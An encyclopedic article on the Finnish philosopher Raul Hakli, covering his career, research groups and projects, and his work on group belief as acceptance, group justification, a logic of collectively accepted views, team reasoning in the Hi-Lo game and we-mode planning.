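# Raul Hakli: a career in social ontology and the philosophy of social robots

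## Education, posts and research groups

Raul Hakli is a Finnish philosopher at the University of Helsinki who writes about groups and robots. His main field is social ontology, the study of what groups, institutions and other social things are and how they exist. It asks, for example, what makes nine people a committee, or what a company consists of besides its staff and documents. The tradition in which Hakli trained answers such questions largely in terms of collective intentionality, the capacity of people to intend, believe or accept things together, as "we". When two people carry a piano downstairs, each intends to do a share of something they are doing together, which is more than having matching private plans. Philosophers call a group a "group agent" when they regard it as having attitudes and performing actions of its own, as journalists do when they report what a government wants.

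Since 2013 Hakli has applied these ideas to social robots, machines designed to engage and connect with people. This work belongs to robophilosophy, a young field that his research group describes, on the University of Helsinki's *About* page, as philosophy "of, for, and by social robotics". Philosophers in the field ask what robots are and how people should treat them, and they work with the people who build robots and the psychologists who study how humans respond to them.

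### From databases to philosophy

Hakli came to philosophy from computer science. He took an MSc in the subject at the University of Helsinki in 1997, according to the university's *People* page. His first publications were on a query language for databases of strings. The computer science bibliography dblp lists these papers, from 1999, 2000 and 2003, on its *Raul Hakli* page. He wrote all of them with Matti Nykänen and Hellis Tamm. Esko Ukkonen also co-wrote two of them, and Gösta Grahne co-wrote the last.

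A string is a sequence of symbols, such as a text or a stretch of DNA. An ordinary database stores a string as a single unit. Users can look it up or compare it with another, but they have only crude ways to query the arrangement of its parts. The language that Hakli and his colleagues implemented was declarative, meaning that the user describes the answer wanted and the machine works out the steps. It also allowed restructuring, which means building new strings from pieces of old ones.

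The change of subject was gradual. In 2003, the year of the last string paper, Hakli and the Helsinki philosopher Raimo Tuomela wrote a workshop paper on cooperation in multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact. His first journal article on group belief followed in 2006. He also kept working with his old colleagues. Between 2008 and 2016 he, Nykänen, Satu Eloranta and Olli Niinivaara published a series of papers on what a program should do when another program tells it something it cannot believe. Their 2011 paper gives a dialogue protocol for such cases, based on a result in logic called interpolation. When two statements contradict each other, there is always a third, using only vocabulary that the two share, which follows from the first and contradicts the second. The program receiving the information can use this third statement to show the sender exactly where they disagree.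 Niinivaara later joined Hakli's group in Helsinki.

### The doctorate and Tuomela's group

Hakli received his PhD in theoretical philosophy in 2010. Finnish universities divide philosophy into theoretical philosophy, which covers logic, knowledge and science, and practical philosophy, which covers ethics, politics and social life. At Helsinki the two disciplines were in different faculties. Hakli was a doctoral candidate in the Faculty of Arts, but his doctorate shared the themes of Tuomela's group, which worked in practical philosophy on the social sciences side.

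Hakli's doctoral supervision also spanned the two disciplines. *International Evaluation of Research and Doctoral Training at the University of Helsinki* (Saari and Moilanen 2012) reproduces a self-assessment by the university's logicians and philosophers of science. It counts Hakli's doctorate twice, once among the proof theory group's degrees and once among those of Tuomela's group, and notes that Tuomela and the logician Sara Negri supervised it jointly. The document also mentions Hakli as an example of the informal deals by which senior researchers shared students and funding and then settled up between departments. Both disciplines had their offices on the fifth and sixth floors of one building, Metsätalo, so they were closer than the organisation chart suggests.

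Tuomela had also moved from theoretical to practical philosophy. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* on PhilPeople, Tuomela (1940–2020) had degrees in psychology, defended a doctoral thesis in theoretical philosophy in 1968 and then held a chair in practical philosophy at Helsinki from 1971 to 2008. He did much to make collective intentionality an organised field, starting its biennial conference series in 1999 and becoming the first president of the International Social Ontology Society in 2012.

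People cooperate much more than standard rational choice theory predicts, especially where each would do better by leaving the effort to others. As Saari and Moilanen document, Tuomela's group set out to explain this with a general theory of cooperation, and made "we-thinking" central to it, against the individualism then dominant in the social sciences. The theory's main distinction is between the we-mode, in which a person thinks and acts as a group member for the group's reasons, and the I-mode, in which the same person thinks and acts privately. Hakli adopted this distinction and has used it ever since.

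The group depended on successive grants. The University of Helsinki's *Curriculum Vitae* of Pekka Mäkelä, later Hakli's closest collaborator, lists him as research assistant to Tuomela in 1996 and researcher in Tuomela's project on the philosophy of social action until 2004. He then held posts in two more Tuomela projects, in 2006–2007 and 2012, and worked on other people's projects in between. There were regular research visits to Munich, where Tuomela also taught. In the wider Helsinki community to which the group belonged, doctoral students attended the same seminars as their professors and routinely wrote papers with them. Hakli's list of publications reflects this practice, with joint work at least as prominent as work under his name alone.

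Hakli, Mäkelä and Kaarlo Miller looked back on the group in a 2023 chapter, "We-mode in Theory and Action", which grew out of a memorial session for Tuomela at a 2021 conference in San Diego. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, the chapter traces three themes of Tuomela's research through their collaboration with him. Miller worked on we-intentions, Hakli on we-reasoning and Mäkelä on collective responsibility. The chapter is an insiders' account and partly a tribute, but the three men's publication records support this division of labour.

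Miller had worked on the subject longest, having published on we-intentions with Tuomela from 1985 onwards. According to their analysis, as given on PhilPeople, a person who we-intends to do something intends to do her part of a joint action, believes that the others will do theirs, and takes all this to be common ground among them. In a 1992 paper they discussed free-riding, where what a person wants for herself conflicts with what she intends as a member of the group, and distinguished absolute we-intentions from conditional ones.

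Miller also worked on how groups reason. The philosopher Philip Pettit had drawn attention to what he called the discursive dilemma, in which a group that settles each question by majority vote can end up with inconsistent views even though every member is consistent. Suppose the three members of a panel agree to close a bridge only if it is both old and damaged. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is only old, and the third thinks it is only damaged. The panel then votes by majority that the bridge is old and that it is damaged, but also votes against closing it. Miller argued in 2003 that many of Pettit's own examples, correctly analysed, do not produce the dilemma, and he favoured having a group base its conclusion on the premises it has accepted. In 2010 he, Hakli and Tuomela combined these lines of work in a joint article on we-reasoning.

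Negri is a specialist in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. Her method, which she developed with Jan von Plato, converts the axioms of a theory into rules of inference, which makes it possible to see what a proof in that theory must look like. Saari and Moilanen list group belief and group acceptance among the topics to which Negri's results apply. This allowed Hakli to turn claims about what groups believe into a formal system and check what followed from them. Hakli and Negri's first joint paper, in 2007, dealt with distributed knowledge, which is roughly what the members of a group would know if they pooled their knowledge.

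A later paper by the two, from 2012, deals with one of the problems this work raised. The deduction theorem, a basic tool of logic, lets one prove "if A, then B" outright after deriving B from the assumption A. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, also has a rule called necessitation, which leads from A to "necessarily A". If one applies necessitation to a mere assumption, the deduction theorem then gives "if A, then necessarily A" for any A. This is absurd, since it may be raining without it being necessary that it rains. Philosophers who use the same logic for knowledge read "necessarily" as "the agent knows", and for them the result is just as bad, since every agent would know every truth.

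In an abstract on PhilPeople, Hakli and Negri argue that the deduction theorem holds in modal logic if the rule of necessitation is applied only to theorems, which are proved without assumptions. Several authors had concluded that the deduction theorem fails, which Hakli and Negri attribute to a faulty notion of derivation from assumptions.

### Aarhus and the return to Helsinki

From 2013 to 2015 Hakli worked at Aarhus University in Denmark, in a group led by the philosopher Johanna Seibt. A publisher's biography calls the post an associate professorship, while the University of Helsinki calls it his postdoctoral period; the first may be his formal job title and the second his career stage. He began working on robots during this time. Seibt's group was developing the field that became robophilosophy, and Hakli contributed what he had learned in Helsinki about joint action and group attitudes.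 He helped organise the first Robophilosophy conference, held in Aarhus in 2014.

Seibt supplied both the subject and a way of working she calls integrative social robotics, in which philosophers, psychologists and engineers plan their studies of robots together. The connection continued after Hakli's stay. From 2021 to 2024, Aarhus, Helsinki and two other Nordic universities ran a project called S-FACTOR, funded by the Nordic research funder NordForsk, to study how human groups perform when a social robot guides their discussion. According to the University of Helsinki's *Research* page, the hope was to make collective decisions more creative and more rational. Mäkelä was the principal investigator in Helsinki. Hakli, who had spent years on the theory of group reasoning, took part and had an unusually direct chance to see it put to use.

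Back in Helsinki, Hakli joined TINT, a centre for the philosophy of social science. It had started as the philosopher Uskali Mäki's project on models and reasoning in the social sciences. Mäkelä was there too, coordinating the national Centre of Excellence in the field from 2013 to 2017. He and Hakli had already taught a course on argumentation together at the Helsinki School of Economics each spring from 2011 to 2013, according to Mäkelä's University of Helsinki CV.

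Mäkelä worked on responsibility. He defended his thesis, *Collective Moral Responsibility: Against Collectivism*, in 2013, and had written with Tuomela on the responsibility of groups. Philosophers already had arguments about whether a company can be to blame, over and above the people in it, and they could try the same arguments on a robot. By 2016 he and Hakli were giving a joint talk on collective responsibility and robotics, and their collaboration led to papers on whether robots can be morally responsible. Alongside their work on robots, they have written together on plans that people make as a group and on the identity of corporations.

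In 2020 the university gave Hakli the title of docent in practical philosophy. Finnish universities confer this title on people who have done substantial independent research since their doctorate and are competent to teach in the field. It does not in itself bring a job or a salary. Ten years after a doctorate in theoretical philosophy, it gave Hakli a formal qualification in the discipline where most of his topics belong. He is now a university researcher in practical philosophy. His PhilPeople profile lists social ontology, the philosophy of social science and epistemology as his areas of specialisation, but not robotics, although a large part of his writing since Aarhus has been about it.

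### The RADAR group

Hakli and Mäkelä lead the University of Helsinki's RADAR group (*Robophilosophy, AI ethics, and Datafication*), which they built up from their collaboration after Hakli's return and which has existed as a group since 2019. Most of its members are philosophers, with varied interests. Tomi Kokkonen studies the evolution of morality and what designers of artificial moral agents might learn from it. Pii Telakivi works on the extended mind, the thesis that a person's thinking can partly take place in devices outside the head. A former member, Kamil Mamak, a lawyer and philosopher, won a European Research Council grant to rethink the foundations of criminal law for a world with robots. The group also teaches, advises companies and public bodies, and helps to develop software.

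The group depends on outside funding, as Tuomela's did, and Hakli's role varies from project to project. His greatest formal responsibility is in Implementing Ethics by Design in AI, which runs from December 2024 to November 2027 under the European Union's Erasmus+ programme. The University of Helsinki names him and Mäkelä as co-principal investigators, although the University of Macerata in Italy hosts the project as a whole. The project aims to train healthcare and human resources workers to recognise ethical problems in AI systems and deal with them in their daily work.

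Mäkelä led ERROR-AI, which the Academy of Finland funded from September 2020 to August 2024. Hakli and Dina Babushkina were its project managers. The project concerned how to divide responsibility among the parties who develop and use AI and robots. The plan was to study actual cases of use instead of imagined future ones.

Hakli has a smaller part in Trust and Value-Sensitive Design, which Mäkelä also leads. It is part of a larger Finnish programme and runs from October 2022 to September 2028. According to the University of Helsinki, it develops frameworks to help designers of algorithmic systems take account of trust, safety and shared public values. The philosophers work with the Utrecht Data School in the Netherlands, which already has such a framework for government decisions about data.

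Two more projects began in 2026. The University of Helsinki mentions a role for the university or the group in each, but does not name Hakli individually. ETHOS, which started in August, is a series of workshops that Helsinki organises with four other Nordic institutions. It examines how people can remain responsible for decisions, more than symbolically, when they rely on AI systems too fast and complex for them to follow. The Natural Resources Institute Finland leads Q-GEN, which runs from September 2026 to August 2029 and studies the use of quantum computing in plant and animal breeding and in developing biomaterials. RADAR heads the university's team of philosophers, legal scholars and sociologists, who are to address ethics, regulation and public acceptance.

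## Group belief as acceptance

Suppose three judges must award a prize for the best novel of the year. Each has a different favourite, but all three rank the same other novel second, so they settle on that one. They announce that it is the best and invite its author to the ceremony. None of the judges believes the announcement, but a newspaper would readily report that the committee thinks this novel is the best. Does the committee believe this, even though none of its members does?

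On the simplest theory, which philosophers call summative, a group believes something when all or most of its members do. By that theory, the committee has no such belief and the newspaper is mistaken. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since the 1980s that such reports are often correct. Gilbert and Pilchman give an everyday example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe, to be pleasant, remarks to Karen that it is a lovely day, and she agrees out of politeness. Fred then joins them and grumbles about the weather. Karen can properly tell him "We think it's a lovely day", whatever she and Joe privately think.

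### Gilbert's and Tuomela's accounts

On Gilbert's own account, people believe something collectively when they are jointly committed to believe it "as a body". They create a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to bind themselves together. None of them can then cancel it alone, the way a person can cancel a private decision by changing her mind. The commitment requires them to speak and act, in the relevant settings, so that together they resemble a single believer. A judge who speaks for the prize committee has to keep to its verdict, although she may say "Personally, I preferred another book". If she leaves out "personally", the others are entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert counts this entitlement as evidence for her account, since merely sharing an opinion does not oblige people to go on expressing it.

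In its basic form, a joint commitment involves every member of the group, which suits a panel of three judges better than a company with thousands of employees. Gilbert allows members to authorise a leader to form views for them. Tuomela's 1992 account made this division of labour central. He distinguished the operative members, whose position and task is to form the group's views, from the rest. For example, a board of directors jointly accepts a view for the company, and the other members tacitly go along with it, or at least ought to.

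Gilbert and Tuomela both distinguish a group's view from the private beliefs of its members. Hakli kept this distinction but asked whether the group's view counts as a belief.

### The argument from the will

The contrast between belief and acceptance comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the matter comes up, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer may be convinced that her client is guilty and still build her case on his innocence. Cohen concluded that organisations accept things rather than believe them, because they have no feelings.

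Most later writers gave feelings a smaller role and listed more differences between belief and acceptance. In the version that Gilbert and Pilchman treat as typical, acceptance is voluntary, aims at usefulness, responds to practical goals, varies with context, need not fit with the rest of what a person holds, and does not come in degrees. Belief differs on every count. The prize committee's verdict looks like acceptance on most of them. The judges chose it because they needed a winner by evening, and none of them has to reconcile it with her own taste.

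The Dutch philosopher Anthonie Meijers drew this conclusion for one class of group views. According to his abstract in ProtoSociology's *Understanding the Social* (2002), collective beliefs range from the "opinion poll" kind, which only sums up what people think, to a strong kind that rests on agreement. A group that holds a view in the strong sense adopts a policy of using it when deliberating about what to do, and practical considerations can legitimately influence that policy. The philosopher of science K. Brad Wray had based his 2001 argument on how groups change their minds. A committee may drop a view because its budget or membership has changed. This would be irrational if the view were a belief, since a budget is no evidence about the quality of a novel, but it need not be wrong if the view is an acceptance.

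Hakli's 2006 paper does not depend on the full list of differences. The part of it that Gilbert and Pilchman discuss concerns the will, and together with Hakli's later descriptions of his view it gives this argument:

1. A person cannot acquire a belief just by deciding to have it.
2. A group can acquire a view of the kind Gilbert describes just by deciding to have it.
3. So a view of this kind is not a belief.
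4. A person can decide to accept something, and members who adopt a view for their group undertake to treat it as true when they act for the group. So the view is an acceptance.

The first premise concerns only direct control over belief. A husband who wants to believe that his wife never flirts can maintain that belief indirectly by looking away whenever a man approaches her, but he cannot form it just by deciding to.

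Gilbert attacked the second premise with the example of a couple, Fran and Trudy, who agree that they need to believe that their future is bright. She argued that they don't collectively believe this until they make a new joint commitment, as when Trudy says "Our future is indeed bright!" and Fran concurs. Hakli answered that "nothing special is required for that", and that no conceptual obstacle prevents a group from forming a view according to its will. Gilbert and Pilchman replied that something may always stop a group with this goal from forming the view. The conversation might break off, or one of the two might have second thoughts. Hakli has the stronger argument, because a person who has decided to post a letter may also meet a friend on the way and forget, yet posting a letter is still a voluntary act.

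### What the believers can say

Philosophers who hold that groups have beliefs are called believers, and their opponents are called rejectionists. Gilbert's other argument for the believers is harder to answer, because she directs it at the claim that group views are acceptances. An acceptance has to come from the will of whoever accepts. Suppose one of six strangers in a railway compartment says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. According to Gilbert, they now have a collective view, and this view first makes them a group. Since the group did not exist a moment earlier, it cannot have willed the view into being.

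A rejectionist can reply that the six people used their wills together, and that a group's will is nothing more than this. Gilbert and Pilchman disagree. They say that when tired professors murmur that a department meeting has gone on long enough, the department acquires a view without having willed it, because it never resolved to adopt one. This standard is demanding. The defence lawyer accepts her client's innocence without first resolving to accept it, and it is not clear why a department should have to resolve first.

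Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, object to the first premise. They take Hakli to argue that beliefs typically arise automatically and involuntarily, as when someone sees a page in front of her, while groups have to deliberate. They reply that people also form beliefs by deliberating, as when they draw inferences or weigh up witnesses' testimony. Small children form mostly automatic beliefs and adults form more considered ones, so perhaps groups are further along the same spectrum. This is a good objection to an argument from automaticity, but it is weaker against the argument from the will. The prize judges could choose their conclusion, while a juror who weighs the evidence for a week still cannot choose which conclusion will convince her.

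Gilbert and Pilchman give the believers' best reply: philosophers developed the concepts of belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, so there is no reason to expect either concept to fit a committee neatly. They suggest studying collective belief in its own right and then asking what it has in common with individual belief. They also observe that the two sides disagree only about how to classify what happens in a committee.

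That is true, and it makes the classification less important. Hakli continues to use the phrase "group belief" in later papers, explaining that he means acceptance. But the classification is still useful if different standards apply to beliefs and acceptances, and his next papers are about such differences.

### Knowledge and reasons

If groups have no beliefs, they would seem to have no knowledge either, because on the traditional analysis knowledge is justified true belief that is not right merely by luck. It would follow that no jury has ever known that a defendant was innocent, which is hard to accept. In a 2007 paper, Hakli asked whether groups could have knowledge without having beliefs. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he answers that they can, provided that knowledge can rest on acceptance as well as on belief. Keith Lehrer had already built his theory of individual knowledge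 on acceptance, and Cohen had allowed knowledge to rest on either state.

A jury might examine the evidence impeccably and find the defendant innocent, although each juror is too prejudiced to believe it. The jury has then accepted a true proposition on good grounds. If acceptance can replace belief as a condition of knowledge, the jury knows that the defendant is innocent, although none of its members does. For this, Hakli requires the members, or perhaps only the operative ones, to agree that together they take the proposition to be their group's view.

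Simion and colleagues think this requirement is too strong. Their main example is a crew bringing a ship into port, with each member taking one bearing or making one adjustment. The crew seems to know the ship's course and speed, even if no one on board has considered the proposition, let alone agreed to it. Simion and colleagues also argue that a government can know that the budget will run out before the year ends without its members having met to accept this, and that groups can have biases, which nobody accepts deliberately. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, notes that people ascribe beliefs even to markets and mobs, which do not meet to agree on anything.

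These cases count against the claim that all group knowledge rests on agreement. In 2007 Hakli asked whether group knowledge is possible without group belief, and the jury case is enough to show that it is. But he then needs either a different account of how the ship's crew knows things or a reason to deny that it knows anything.

The jury's finding also has to be justified. In a 2011 paper, "On Dialectical Justification of Group Beliefs", Hakli argued that acceptances need a different kind of justification from beliefs. Someone who looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining may be justified without being able to give a reason. She did not choose the belief, and it is enough that her eyes are working properly. A group that accepts a view could have accepted another view or none, so Hakli holds that its acceptance is justified only if the group can give reasons for it.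 He applies the same rule to individuals who accept something voluntarily.

A group's justification has to rest on the group's own reasons. Hakli's example is a group of weather forecasters who accept a joint forecast that none of them personally believes, so the group's justification cannot simply be the sum of its members' justifications. Conversely, a jury may not use hearsay as a reason, even if every juror has heard a damning rumour. *When Do Groups Know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a theory on which a group possesses a reason when its members jointly accept it as the group's reason, or would do so. How good the reason is depends separately on things like evidence and reliability.

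If every acceptance needs a reason, and the group must accept that reason too, then a familiar regress follows, in which each reason needs another without end. Hakli agrees that there is no final stopping point, because in principle someone can challenge any reason. But he uses a dialectical theory, on which being justified requires an ability to justify. A group can have this ability without having gone through an infinite series of reasons, just as a chess player can answer any ordinary opening without having played every game. How much the group must be able to say depends on who challenges it and what they already grant. This makes justification social and, in a way, contextual, though Hakli denies that it leads to any strong form of relativism. The theory also offers some protection against groups that leave inconvenient facts off their list of official reasons. How much protection it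 offers depends on the critics, who can raise those facts and ask for an answer.

### A logic of accepted views

The third strand of this work is formal. Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, took an existing logic of acceptance, by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues, and applied Negri's proof-theoretic method to it. In the resulting system a search for a proof may fail in a way that yields a counterexample, so one can also show that something does not follow. The most important principle, slightly simplified, is this:

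A(G:i) p → A(m:i) p

The left side means that the members of group G, acting together in institution i, accept p. The right side means that m, who can be any member of G, accepts p as a member of i. The formula applies only when the members are acting together in i.

Hakli and Negri borrow an example from Gilbert in which the same three people make up a college's Food Committee and its Library Committee. As the Food Committee, they accept that college members have to eat too much starch. It follows that each of them accepts this as a member of the Food Committee, but not that they accept it as the Library Committee, and nothing follows about what any of them privately believes. It does follow that, as the Library Committee, they accept that the Food Committee holds this view. A computer program that deals with several organisations could use such inferences to keep track of who has committed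 to what in which organisation.

The system also exposed a confusion between two meanings of "accept". Suppose that two of the prize judges have the authority to decide for all three, and they choose a novel that the third has voted against. By the rule for such "legislators", the committee accepts the verdict. By the formula above, the third judge accepts it too, so she accepts both the verdict and its opposite. In Hakli and Negri's analysis, a member accepts a view before the decision by voting for it, but afterwards she accepts the group's view whenever she acts as a member, however she voted. They conclude that a logic of this kind should model either how groups form their views or what follows from the views they have. To combine the two, it would need separate operators or a way of representing time.

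They treat the discursive dilemma similarly. They show that a court can contradict itself about whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract if it treats majority rule as a law of logic that applies to every question. They propose that the group should apply majority rule only to the questions it has decided to vote on. This removes the contradiction, though they concede that the choice of questions can still determine the verdict.

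### Lackey's objection about lies

The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey has objected that accounts like Gilbert's provide no way to distinguish what a group believes from what it lies about. In her hypothetical example, on the Oxford University Press blog, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris know that smoking is dangerous but jointly agree that the company's position will be that it is safe. They openly commit themselves to this position and will rebuke any director who departs from it. On a joint acceptance account, the company then believes that smoking is safe and is sincere when it says so, even though this is about as clear a corporate lie as one could find.

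*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) connects three of Lackey's four tests for a theory of group belief with the earlier objection by Wray, Meijers and Hakli that Gilbert makes it too easy for groups to choose what they believe. Lackey draws a different conclusion from theirs, keeping group belief but tying it to the members again. She requires that a significant percentage of the operative members hold the belief and that their grounds for it, taken together, not be incoherent. Neither the prize committee nor the tobacco company meets these conditions.

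The objection as it stands does not apply to Hakli, because he never held that the company believes smoking to be safe and so does not have to call its statement sincere. But if groups have no beliefs, no group believes what it says, and something else must distinguish a lying company from an honest one. The natural proposal is that a group lies when it asserts, in order to deceive, something it does not accept. How this applies depends on what acceptance means. If accepting something means using it as a premise, Philip Morris does not accept that smoking is safe. It has only agreed to say so, while planning its legal defence and its research on the assumption that smoking kills. The prize committee does act on its verdict, down to the stickers, so its announcement is not a lie, even if readers would be disappointed to learn how the judges reached the verdict.

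Hakli's stated requirement is that the members agree to take something as the view of their group, but it seems the tobacco directors could meet this requirement with a show of hands. And since acceptance varies with context, the company might claim to accept one thing in its press office and the opposite in its laboratories. To rule this out, Hakli would have to add that a group's public statements must match the premises on which it makes its serious decisions, which his view allows him to do.

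### Collective acceptance and institutions

A committee cannot make a novel good or a cigarette safe by accepting that it is, but money seems to be different. According to collective acceptance theories of institutions, the best known of which is John Searle's, certain pieces of paper are money because people collectively accept them as money. The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala criticised these theories in his 2016 book *Understanding Institutions*. He explains institutions in terms of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do, such as driving on the right.

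According to PhilPeople's summary of the dispute, Guala charges, among other things, that at least some collective acceptance theories commit their proponents to an antinaturalist methodology, on which social science cannot work like the natural sciences. The reasoning is that if our acceptance makes something money, we can hardly be wrong about what money is. Social scientists would then learn about money by analysing our concepts, with little need for observation and experiment. But economists discover things about money that surprise the people who use it.

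In 2018, Hakli, Mäkelä and the political theorist S. M. Amadae defended collective acceptance theories in "Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?". They saw the dispute as one about what kind of philosophy is relevant to the social sciences. Collective acceptance theorists have a possible answer to the charge. People's acceptance may determine which pieces of paper are money, but they can still need ordinary empirical work to learn what causes inflation or why they accept the paper. The incentives Guala describes could well be part of the explanation. Recessions are a harder case for the theory, because a society can go through one without anybody having the concept, and so without anybody accepting anything about it.

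## From group reasoning to social robots

Once a group has accepted a goal, its members have to work out what each of them should do to achieve it, often separately. For example, two friends might have agreed to have lunch tomorrow but forgotten to say where. Both prefer the same one of two restaurants, each knows that the other does, and neither can reach the other. Hakli (2016) used a case of this kind in *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*, a talk he gave in Toulouse. Nearly everyone would go to the restaurant they both prefer, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why that is the rational choice.

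### The Hi-Lo game

Game theorists study such cases with a game called Hi-Lo. Each of two players picks High or Low without knowing what the other picks. The first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In standard game theory, each player looks for the best reply to what the other might do. Anna should choose High if Ben chooses High, and Low if he chooses Low. This gives two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither player can do better by changing alone: both choose High, or both choose Low. Best-reply reasoning gives the players no grounds for picking one equilibrium over the other.

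Anna could try to estimate what Ben will do. If she thinks he will choose High with probability p, she can expect 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better whenever p is more than one third. But Ben's choice depends on his estimate of hers. She might assume he is equally likely to choose either, which makes High better for her. If he reasons the same way, however, he is certain to choose High, so her answer is right but the assumption behind it is false.

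The economist Michael Bacharach proposed that people in this position reason as a team. They ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Anna alone can only choose a row, but the two of them together can choose any of the four cells. The top left cell is best for them, so each does the part that leads there. Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, connected this idea with Tuomela's we-mode. Their version of the reasoning, slightly reworded, has three steps:

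1. We intend to maximise the group's utility.
2. Our both choosing High is the only way to maximise it.
3. Therefore I will do my part, which is to choose High.

If the first step is only that Anna intends this and Ben intends it too, the argument doesn't establish which option they should choose. Each of them then knows that High is best if the other chooses High and that Low is best if the other chooses Low.

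Caring about a group isn't always enough to make people cooperate. In what Tuomela called the pro-group I-mode, a person adopts the group's goal but pursues it as she would a private one. This doesn't help in Hi-Lo, because the players' interests already coincide and there is no selfishness to overcome. According to Bacharach, a person who identifies with a group first comes to want what is good for it, and then comes to see the group as the one making the decision. Someone in the pro-group I-mode has made only the first change. Hakli and colleagues concluded that Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's view that the we-mode cannot be reduced to the I-mode.

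The we-mode also involves more than a pattern of reasoning. Anna could go through the three steps only to get her own lunch and still arrive at the right restaurant. If someone then offered her a better lunch elsewhere, nothing in her reasons would stop her from accepting. In the we-mode, she acts for the group's reasons and is committed to Ben as well as to herself. The goal must also be collective, so that it cannot be satisfied for one unless it is satisfied for both.

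Hakli and colleagues criticised both standard game theory and Bacharach for paying too little attention to what happens before the decision. Anna and Ben can reason as a team only because they have already learned each other's tastes. The 2010 paper therefore describes we-reasoning in stages, with people sharing information before they choose.

### Does team reasoning need a group?

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objected that the three steps don't require a group agent. Anna and Ben could each intend to maximise the group's utility, see that this requires both of them to choose High, and choose it.

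In his Toulouse talk, Hakli conceded that the wording was misleading and rebuilt the argument. People do not intend to maximise utility functions, which theorists use to model their choices. The friends intend to have lunch together. Either restaurant would do, but they prefer one, and a rational agent takes the better way to its goal. Each can reason that *we* will go to the better restaurant, and therefore I will go there. The first conclusion is a group intention. Without it, Anna has an intention that either restaurant would satisfy, and she controls only where she goes herself.

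An individualist could still add a rule to individual rationality that tells each person to do her part in the best combination when everyone knows which one it is. Hakli could reply that this amounts to team reasoning, since Anna would be choosing by comparing combinations that she cannot bring about alone. The two sides would then have little left to disagree about, because Hakli does not believe in an extra agent besides the two friends, only in individuals who reason from their group's point of view.

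In *Joint actions*, Seumas Miller (2023), a strict individualist and not Hakli's co-author Kaarlo Miller, questions whether anyone can satisfactorily separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode. If not, Tuomela's main distinction, between the we-mode and the I-mode, is in doubt, because the pro-group I-mode is a variety of the I-mode. Hi-Lo gives Tuomela a partial answer because it separates two ways of reasoning, but it does not address the commitments that are also supposed to set the we-mode apart.

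It is clearer that people choose High than that they reason as a team. Hakli noted that their behaviour fits the theory well, but that nobody knows whether team reasoning, or any explicit reasoning, produces it. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) reported two studies of games in which players must match each other's choices without communicating. They found that coordination was related to how far players identified with each other. This is what one would expect if players reasoned as a team, but it cannot show whether they did.

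### Planning in the we-mode

In *Planning in the We-mode*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2017) argued that Tuomela had explained only how group members choose their next action. A group can settle lunch with one decision, but painting a house takes many, and running a company takes far more. Large groups also need plans because they keep their goals for years while their members come and go.

Hakli and Mäkelä drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. In his theory, a plan settles some questions in advance, so that a person with limited time does not have to reopen them at every step. It also rules out conflicting options and raises new questions about how to carry it out. They reasoned that groups need plans at least as much as individuals do, because group members have limited time too, and must also coordinate their actions.

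Hakli and Mäkelä saw a close relationship between planning and team reasoning. Decision theorists usually assume that a person should choose an action by evaluating that action alone. Planners and team reasoners both violate this principle, since a planner takes today's step because it belongs to the best plan, and a team reasoner does her part because it belongs to the best joint action. The decision theorist Paul Weirich replied that the value of a plan's first step should already include the plan's future benefits, so plans need no separate evaluation. Hakli and Mäkelä answered that agents with limited resources need plans in order to deliberate at all, and that for both Bratman and Tuomela prior commitments are reasons in their own right. Bratman had accepted planning without team reasoning, and Tuomela the reverse. Hakli and Mäkelä thought that anyone who accepts one may as well accept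 the other.

In we-mode planning, the group first adopts a plan for everyone, and the members then derive their own parts from it. In I-mode planning, individuals start with their own plans and adjust them until they fit together. Hakli and Mäkelä use Bratman's distinction between a plan as a recipe and a plan as a commitment to answer the objection that all planning starts with individuals because a group can only get a plan from its members. Someone can have a plan for roasting lamb without intending to roast any. In the we-mode, the members propose recipes, and nobody is committed to one until the group has accepted it.

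Hakli and Mäkelä's main example against Bratman concerns people who have agreed to paint a house red and to each bring a can of paint at half past nine. At nine they are in different shops, unable to reach each other, and realise they never chose between oil and latex paint, which do not mix. They share a policy of preferring oil. Team reasoners would all buy oil paint. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, Bratman's agents have adopted the policy for deliberating together, and Bratman does not explain how they should use it alone. The example exposes a gap in his theory more than it refutes it, and they think he could fill the gap by adopting team reasoning. He would then have to ask whether he could still explain shared activity using only what individual planning requires, as he set out to do.

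Hakli's view of Bratman became stricter around this time. In their February 2016 manuscript, he and Mäkelä considered players who each think "I intend that we maximise group utility" and said that the resulting argument for High was essentially team reasoning or close to it. In the Toulouse talk in April, Hakli said that the same argument was valid but ordinary reasoning about a necessary means.

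Tuomela replied in the same volume with a *Response to Raul Hakli’s and Pekka Mäkelä’s critical paper*. He agreed that his theory needed an account of planning, calling it "not a finished theory", and found theirs acceptable. He asked for more detail on how groups assign tasks and for a clearer separation between what happens at the group level and at the member level. He disagreed with them about people who reason independently from shared values, whom he did not consider a typical case of the we-mode. Members of a real group, he said, also have a common ethos and a history that help them find the right solution.

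### Building a tower with a robot

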